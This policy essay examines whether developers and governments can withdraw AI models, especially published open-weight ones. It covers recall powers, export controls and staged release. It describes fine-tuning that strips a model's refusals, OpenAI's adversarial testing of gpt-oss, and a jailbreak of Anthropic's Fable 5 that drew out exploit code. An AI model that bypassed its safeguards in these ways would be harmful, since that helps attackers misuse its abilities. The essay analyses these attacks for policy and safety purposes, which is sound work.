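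Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but tests by other researchers produce much worse results. Casper and colleagues say that the best independently tested defences withstand several hundred steps of this training, and that longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. AISI writes that people can undo current methods in minutes.

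O'Brien and colleagues quote one explanation from earlier research, that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a developer can't expect a short course of training at the end to remove abilities learned over months of pretraining. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant training for much longer or during pretraining, but they acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits.

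No defence of this kind can be absolute, because enough further training can teach a model anything. The realistic aim is to make tampering take more effort than it is worth. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps, which can mislead because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but it is unclear whether that is much of an obstacle. Because one person can publish an altered model for everyone else, a defence has to stop the most skilled person who tries, not just the average user.

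### Attacking the model before anyone else can

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can still find out what the model would do without them. Before release, it can fine-tune the model for harmful uses under secure conditions and measure the result. If it tests only the version it plans to publish, it will learn how often that version refuses, but little about what someone could make from it.

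The main example is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which the company postponed in July 2025, shortly before the planned launch, and published in August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed more time to test "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI's Aidan Clark added, "This one can't be deprecated." Less than three months before the postponement, the company had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, within days of releasing it.

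Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could alter the model extensively but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They first trained a version that almost never refused, then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further to do as well as possible in each field.

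In biology the hostile training made a clear difference, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered gpt-oss beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more tests. On those, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

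The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level puzzles, where its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too early.

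OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

The tests were far better than anything other developers had reported. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published results from such tests done before release. But several choices could have skewed the results in either direction. The team altered only gpt-oss, so it understated what an attacker could do with rival open-weight models, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss look larger. The team also used fairly small training sets and simple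 tools, and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all of this and describe their results as noisy.

The estimate can also become outdated, because someone in 2027 can attack the same gpt-oss weights with whatever training methods and tools exist by then. Poor time management and clumsy tool use limited the model in 2025, and better software around it might reduce both weaknesses. A company that only hosted its model could repeat the test each year and withdraw the model if the result changed. OpenAI can repeat the test too, but it cannot withdraw the published weights if the result is bad.

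A good test result would also leave doubt. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. That is also true of hosted models, but their developers can change or withdraw them if they learn of a danger later.

### Releasing later, to fewer people, or under lock

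Because no safeguard inside the weights is dependable, a developer may prefer to keep some control over access. It can delay publication, restrict who gets the weights, or publish them in a form that runs only with permission.

In a staged release, the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. Until then, the developer has all the powers of a host, including the ability to withdraw the model. Someone would probably have noticed the faulty medical advice in the first weeks, and the developer could have corrected it before anyone had a copy. Security teams also get time to use the model on their own software before attackers can run it privately.

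Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Tse and colleagues, in an account Z.AI helped write, say that vetted security firms tested the model first, then wider hosted access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored highest on an exploit-detection test in Z.AI's own comparison, and the company planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch.

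Two weeks is enough to find an obvious fault but perhaps not a rare one. Moonshot has left similarly short gaps between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a technical reason for the gap, which is that the company was working with hosting firms to make the rollout reliable. When the hosted model launched, Moonshot also promised the weights by 27 July. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, promising the weights by 4 November. A developer can break such a promise if something goes wrong, but a fixed date means that anyone who wants to stop publication has to make the case for it. Staging would be a better safeguard if the developer named the findings that would delay or cancel publication.

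A developer also learns little from the hosted stage about what people will do once they can change the weights. As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues discuss letting users fine-tune the model on the developer's computers first. The developer can then watch what they try to make and can still shut down the service, but the people it most needs to watch may wait until they can download the weights.

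Access for vetted researchers can last indefinitely. In the safer form, researchers study the model on the developer's computers, where they can see internal workings that ordinary customers can't. The developer can still withdraw the model, but it also decides who gets access, which is a problem if it wants to avoid its critics. Developers can restrict ordinary use in the same way. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking ability.

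In the riskier form, approved researchers receive the weights. The developer then depends on every recipient's honesty and computer security, because any of them can publish the weights. Meta tried this with the first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta could hold researchers to their agreements, but it couldn't get the files back.

Restricting weights to approved hardware would come closer to giving a published model an off switch. The developer would encrypt the file, and a chip would decrypt and run it only with an authorised key. Whoever issues the keys would hold the remaining power to withdraw the model. That could be the developer, the chip maker or an agency that both have to obey, and their interests may differ.

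Encrypting the weights so that a chip needs a key to run them would allow withdrawal only if the keys expired, because a chip with a permanent key could run the model for ever. If the chip needed a new key each month, it would have to contact an issuer to get one. A clinic could then keep its patient records on its own machine but still lose the model if it missed a renewal or the issuer went bankrupt. Anyone who extracted the decrypted weights even once could publish an unlocked copy.

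These methods are still mostly theoretical for large models. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated such encryption at frontier scale. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking would suit more than niche uses, because it needs specialised chips that many developers and users can't afford. Chips could also calculate with weights that stay encrypted throughout, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

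A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own server. Users would need the server for every answer, so the developer could stop the model by switching the server off. But the constant exchange of data makes the model slower, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. Researchers don't yet know how much of a big model would have to be withheld to prevent this.

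A more selective version would withhold only the dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues describe early work that sorts chosen abilities into separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer can leave some out of the published weights. Researchers have shown this only in small models. A biology module could stay on a server for approved laboratories while everyone else downloads the rest of the model. The developer could still withdraw the biology module, but it would have no more control over the published part than over any other open-weight model.

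## What governments can still do after publication

A government can still give orders to the people and companies that store a published model, run it or build products on it, and punish those who disobey, although neither it nor the developer can delete weights that people have already downloaded. Such orders work on people and companies that the government can find and that have something to lose, but it probably can't find many of those it would most like to stop.

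### A recall order from Brussels

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, enforcement was due to begin in August 2026 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. Under *Recital 104*, an open-source licence does not exempt a model that presents a systemic risk.

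Article 3 of the Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, which are products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply, and recalling it means trying to get it back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover "any measure aiming to" achieve the result, so if the Commission applied them to models, a developer could arguably comply by making a serious attempt.

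If the Commission asked Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, Moonshot could stop serving the model to Europeans, delete its files from Hugging Face, offer a safer replacement and write to the businesses it knows are using K3. It could not disable a copy on a hospital's server in Lisbon. The recall might not cover a hobbyist's copy, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

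The Commission can address such a request only to a provider, meaning whoever developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Someone who re-uploads Moonshot's files as a mirror is not a provider, and neither are most people who fine-tune a model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The detailed rules that took effect on 10 August 2026, which Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises, cover how the Commission tests models and imposes fines, but not how to carry out a recall.

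National authorities can act against some of the businesses that build on a model. Under *Article 83*, they can restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk AI system if its provider fails to correct certain formal faults, such as missing technical documentation. If the start-up's health assistant counted as high-risk, an authority could order it off the market without help from the developer of the underlying model. But the authority would have to act against each product separately, and could do so only if the product itself failed to comply.

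Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, doubts that the EU can enforce much against foreign developers of open models. A developer with no European office has no assets there to seize, and one that gives its model away loses no sales if Europe bans it. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. Cerqueira Da Costa puts DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi entirely beyond the EU's reach, but this is an overstatement. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has data centres in Germany, and Moonshot sells hosted access to Kimi. A regulator could threaten both businesses, though even a developer that complied couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

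### Export law before and after publication

American export controls apply to weights only until someone publishes them. The Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology or software goes abroad. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations stop applying to unclassified technology or software once its owner makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, guidance from SLAC, an American national laboratory.

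The Biden administration kept this exemption when it tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new control for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control covered only closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send its secret weights to one firm in China, but not to publish them. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to keep secrets from a rival, because published weights are no longer secret, but much less sense if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them.

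The rule's licence requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration told officials not to enforce them and promised to rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In June 2026 the policy analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

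The U.S. Commerce Department could also decide to control published weights. It already controls certain encryption software even after publication, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. If it did the same for weights, an American who re-uploaded a dangerous model might be breaking the law. Just Security has argued against export controls on open models because developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would also not stop someone in another country from running a mirror from files they already have.

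*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep the weights of Moonshot's next model in China, but Kimi K3's weights are already outside the country.

### Download sites and hosting companies

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A June 2026 order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models worldwide. The company could do this because every user depended on its computers. Open-weight models have no single supplier, but many users get them from a few large sites and hosting firms.

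Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national courts and authorities can already order a site such as Hugging Face to act against illegal content. But weights are usually legal to hold and share, so a government would first need a law making a particular model or kind of model illegal. It could then make the files much harder to find by ordering sites to remove them, though people could still get them from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, or from one another.

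According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), American officials considered two other measures after Moonshot released Kimi K3. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require companies to get a licence before supplying those developers with controlled American goods. The other was an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

The Entity List would be a poor way to stop downloads, because it restricts exports to listed companies, and someone downloading weights is receiving them from the company. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list. The House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee jointly reported that NIST nevertheless identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released. Being on the list may make it harder for Z.AI to buy chips for its next model, but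 anyone in the United States can download the current one.

Liability for hosting would have a larger effect. A firm that sells access to Kimi K3 knows it is running the model and can stop. If every American host stopped, customers without their own hardware would have to find a foreign host or change models. More than 230 companies and organisations, together with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. They have commercial reasons to object, but liability would also harm ordinary customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers pay attention to the firms that provide access to models, and drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. A host could, for example, suspend customers who abuse a model and keep offering it to everyone else.

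Companies that only rent out machines are less useful to regulators, because the customer chooses what to run and the company may never check what it is. The Biden administration proposed that American cloud firms report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump later revoked the executive order behind it. The reporting requirement would have applied to training, and someone who rents a machine to run a downloaded model may not train anything.

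### Why large models are easier to reach

Renting hardware matters because few people own enough of it to run the largest models. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip, but Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20.

Compression helps less than it does with smaller models because Moonshot has already done most of it, storing Kimi K3 at about 4.5 bits per weight. Cutting that to 2 bits would still leave about 700 gigabytes and would probably make the model noticeably worse. An owner can also keep the weights in ordinary memory or on a fast drive, but the model then answers slowly. That might be acceptable for a single question about a chemical, but it would seriously handicap an attacker whose hacking agent has to take thousands of steps.

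Most use of a model as large as Kimi K3 has to take place in data centres, which have owners, contracts and large electricity bills. A government could therefore prevent much of that use by giving orders to a fairly small number of companies. It would have almost no chance of stopping people from using gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a good home computer.

This advantage probably won't last for any given level of ability. Hardware gets cheaper, and developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which gives the small models some of the large models' skills. An ability that requires a data centre in 2026 may need only a desktop a few years later, and the government will have no new opportunity to stop the files from spreading.

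The United States also controls access to chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The rule should make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model and to serve the current one from abroad. But it applies based on who gets the computing power, not on which model they run, so a German manufacturer with its own copy of Kimi K3 can keep running it, as can a criminal who rents a few chips under a false name.

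### Chinese models inside American companies

A government can't stop a business from using a model unless it knows that the business uses it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating three American companies and published their findings on 20 November 2026. They concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but much of this use is "hard to track". The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the findings, describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them.

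Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It runs them on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use the models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the preceding year, according to the committees' figure in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but download figures don't identify the companies using them.

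DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. If Congress had banned Moonshot's models before then, a bank whose programmers used Cursor could have broken the law without knowing it.

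The committees want an "AI bill of materials", which would show buyers the models inside a product. This would have helped Cursor's customers. It would work less well against a supplier that lied, because anyone can rename a derivative model and a regulator would need technical tests to prove where it came from. It also would not cover models that people use privately and never sell.

Even when officials know who uses a model, an effective ban may have to be stricter than a ban on ordinary software. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already installed there. It did not forbid Americans to keep using those copies, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. If the government cut off Alibaba in the same way, Airbnb's copy of Alibaba's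 Qwen model would work as well as before. The government would have to forbid Airbnb to use the model and then check that it had stopped.

### The comparison with Huawei

The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid to have it removed. Sharma writes that the programme began with $1.9 billion, that approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and that the work is unfinished after six years.

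The chairmen think AI models could be worse than radios on towers, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They are right that this makes models harder to trace, but their warning of another costly removal is less convincing. DoorDash told them that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model can require a lot of testing, but it doesn't require physical work on towers. DoorDash has plenty of engineers, so a small hospital might take longer, though probably not six years.

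Sharma, too, thinks the comparison fails for the weights themselves. Governments can't embargo them like equipment or remove them like radios, and the supplier loses control of them too. Beijing could not shut down Airbnb's assistant by ordering Alibaba to withdraw Qwen. Sharma finds the comparison much stronger for what surrounds the weights, such as chips, cloud services, trained engineers and the next release. In Sharma's view, a country becomes dependent because it needs the supplier's newer models, and having old copies doesn't remove that need.

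This dependence gives a government some influence over businesses, which will often want new models and official approval to use them, but none over someone who is happy with the weights they have.

### What a government can remove from its own computers

According to Sharma, Congress has restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchasing, and a ban on downloading them might not be lawful. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Inside a single organisation, such an order can come close to a real withdrawal. The Pentagon doesn't need DeepSeek's help because it owns its computers, can search them and can discipline staff who disobey.

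A Pentagon ban on DeepSeek's models works only to the extent that the Pentagon knows what its software is built on. A contractor could supply a tool built on DeepSeek's weights under another name, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's, and the staff using it might not know. A ban on one developer also does not cover others, such as Alibaba.

The committees would go further and bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations in all, including a ban on using the models for sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A company that sells to both the government and private customers may find it simpler to drop Chinese models than to maintain two versions of its product. A purchasing rule can therefore change which models people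 use outside the government without banning private use.

But a rule about which models an organisation runs does not protect it from the models other people run. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have done the same even if the banks had banned DeepSeek from all their own machines.

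### Making possession a crime

A state can also make it illegal to possess a model. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that the person generated any images with the tool.

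The offence applies to private copies, which a recall request to the developer can't reach. Police who find such a tool on a suspect's laptop can seize the laptop, which takes that copy out of use. Sites that share image generators also have a strong reason to remove anything the offence covers. The offence is especially useful because offenders often make these images with modified open-weight models.

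The offence's scope depends on the words "made or adapted". Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on abusive images has adapted it to produce such images and commits the offence. Having the original model is not covered because it is a general image generator, even though it can produce such images with some effort. An offender could keep only the general model and make an adapted version when needed, although having that version even briefly would be a crime.

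Police also have to find the copy. Weights on an encrypted drive look like any other encrypted data, and running them creates no network traffic. British officers usually find illegal files because they are already investigating someone. They also have no authority over a copy in another country. Laws against possessing abuse images have the same weaknesses, but few people consider that a reason to repeal them. Those laws still deter some people and allow the police to act against others.

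A similar offence would be much harder to justify for a general-purpose language model. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep a tool made for generating child abuse images, but the hospital in Lisbon has an excellent reason to keep Kimi K3. If a government made possessing Kimi K3 a crime because the model is good at hacking, it would turn thousands of security teams, researchers and businesses into offenders unless it gave them licences. They would delete their copies well before most of the people who wanted to hack them did. A narrower law could apply only to versions altered for attacks, but these are hard to tell apart from the versions security teams use for testing.

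### How close these powers come to withdrawal

Suppose the United States, the EU and the UK all tried to get rid of Kimi K3 using every power described here, including those that are still only proposals. The large hosting firms could stop serving it within days, and Hugging Face could delete the files and block exact copies. Government departments could remove it within a month or so. Businesses that had built it into their products might take half a year. After that, most people in those countries would have no practical way to use the model, although some copies would remain.

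The model would still be available from hosts in China and other countries that had not joined the campaign. A foreign intelligence service with its own data centre would be unaffected. Criminals could rent machines from a careless supplier, or wait until suitable hardware became cheap. For gpt-oss-20b, the same campaign would mainly affect people who obey the law, because everyone else could run the model at home.

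None of these powers can withdraw a model, in the sense of making it unavailable to everyone who has been using it. They reduce how many people use a model and how much computing power they can devote to it. As with delisting, this helps most against harms that grow with use, and far less against a harm that one capable group could cause with one copy.

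## Who holds the power to withdraw a model: the company, the state or nobody

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, and a government can order the company to do so. Once the weights are public, neither can withdraw the model for everyone. How much the public loses depends on how much control it had over the hosted model.

### Software is easy to reverse, but its owner has to want to

An AI model is in some ways easier to correct than a company or a government. A developer that has kept last month's weights can reload them and get exactly the same model back. It can also retrain the model, test the new version on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and discard it if it is worse. Nobody can return a tax office or an oil company to an earlier state, because the staff remember what has happened since, the contracts still bind, and the people in charge often have reasons to resist.

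Courts can overturn an institution's decisions, legislatures can rewrite its rules and voters can dismiss a government. These remedies are slow and often fail, but people outside the institution can start them. A patient, for example, can sue a hospital without its consent. Someone harmed by a hosted model can't roll back its weights, because only the private firm that holds them can do that, and it can refuse unless the law compels it.

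The power to withdraw a system helps only if its owner is willing to use it. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a simple automated calculation to claim money back from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials could have switched the calculation off quickly, but they kept using it until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that debts calculated this way were unlawful. It later promised to repay about A$720 million. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, largely because it agreed with its critics.

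AI is technically easier to correct than governments and companies are. But a government or a company usually holds the power to withdraw a model, so someone may have to correct that institution first.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including small AI systems called classifiers that served as filters. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack.

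Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

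Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order did not require this, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, points out that customers register with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Knowing their location would not have been enough, because the order barred access for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Toronto.

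According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain why.

The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that someone had also claimed on X, two days before the order, to have defeated the model's safeguards.

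The White House and Anthropic described the jailbreak differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) reports this account, in which the order was a reluctant last resort.

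Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

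Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, because it badly wanted its product back, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to weigh against the results.

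The results are less reassuring about what a better jailbreak might have done. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the safeguards kept that ability from the public. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. An official could reasonably have worried about that, but it is harder to see why Amazon's report made the worry urgent.

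On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned from 1 July.

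DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### What the order shows about hosted models

The Commerce Department relied on a credible threat against Anthropic, because it could not withdraw a hosted model itself. Anthropic obeyed, although it thought the order was a mistake. A state that has power over a developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model from the whole world in an evening. It can also have the model restored, because the developer still has the weights and the users still have their accounts.

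Export law was an awkward basis for the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the order might have controlled: the weights, the dangerous answers a model might give, and any access to the running model. He thinks the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected its foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

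To apply export controls to a model's customers, the Commerce Department had to treat answering a prompt as an export. Its past advice goes against this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. The department might answer that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable's answers and so acquire much of its ability. But according to the essay, export rules don't treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release. Rozenshtein, however, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

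No court settled the question before the models were available again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The public had little say in this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of such models. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to another part of the department. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already written to Lutnick to ask what standard the department had applied and whether equally capable open-weight models remained in unrestricted use (Office of Rep. Liccardo,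 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should first set standards and a process. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement that night, accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a "transparent, fair, clear" process based on technical facts. Until such a process exists, public control over a hosted model depends heavily on which officials are in office and how they get on with the company.

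### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June instead of hosting the model, the export regulations' exemption for published technology would have covered those weights by the time the letter arrived. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exemption even for the models it hosted. That seems doubtful, since the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 had no way to download it.

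Commerce has its clearest legal authority over weights that only the company has. Its authority over access to a hosted model is uncertain, and under these rules it has none over weights that anyone can download.

A different law would not have helped much. The letter went to one company because one company controlled every copy. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could have closed its own service and deleted the files from its page, but officials would then have had to write to each hosting firm in turn, and there might have been many. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found that nine providers were offering Z.AI's model GLM-5.2 by the day after its weights were published on 16 June. A company running the model on its own machines could have kept using it.

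Anthropic's repair would also have failed if the weights had been public, because anyone running a downloaded copy could have left out the new classifier and trained away the model's refusals. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, publishing Fable 5's weights would have given everyone something close to Mythos 5.

If the weights had been published, customers would also have kept access to a model they relied on. Instead, they lost it for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak that seems to have added little to what other models could do.

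### Models advertised as safe from Washington

Other developers saw the shutdown as a selling point for their own models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that three releases in the following days were responses to it, not coincidences. The three differ widely in how much independence they offer.

The Chinese company Z.AI gave GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later. Its announcement, as quoted in FeedBagel's *GLM-5.2 Open-Sourced*, called the restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable". Z.AI promises "no regional limits" in the model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*. It must have trained a model of this size well before the order, so the order can explain that slogan and perhaps the release date, but not why Z.AI built the model. The promise is still useful,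 because a German manufacturer that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, provided it has hardware for a 1.51-terabyte file.

The city government of Rio de Janeiro published Rio 3.5 Open 397B, a model from its own IT company. According to Prefeitura Rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, the city made the model by merging Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with another open-weight model, Nex-N2-Pro, and then training the result on the outputs of a stronger model. The city also admitted that it had first uploaded the wrong file. IplanRIO's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a listing under an unrelated account, describes the model as further trained from Qwen and does not mention the merge.

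Rio's officials can run, alter or retire their model without asking anyone. But they depend on Alibaba and others for the next base model, unless they can pay to train one themselves. If Alibaba kept its next model private, the city's model would still work but would slowly fall behind newer ones.

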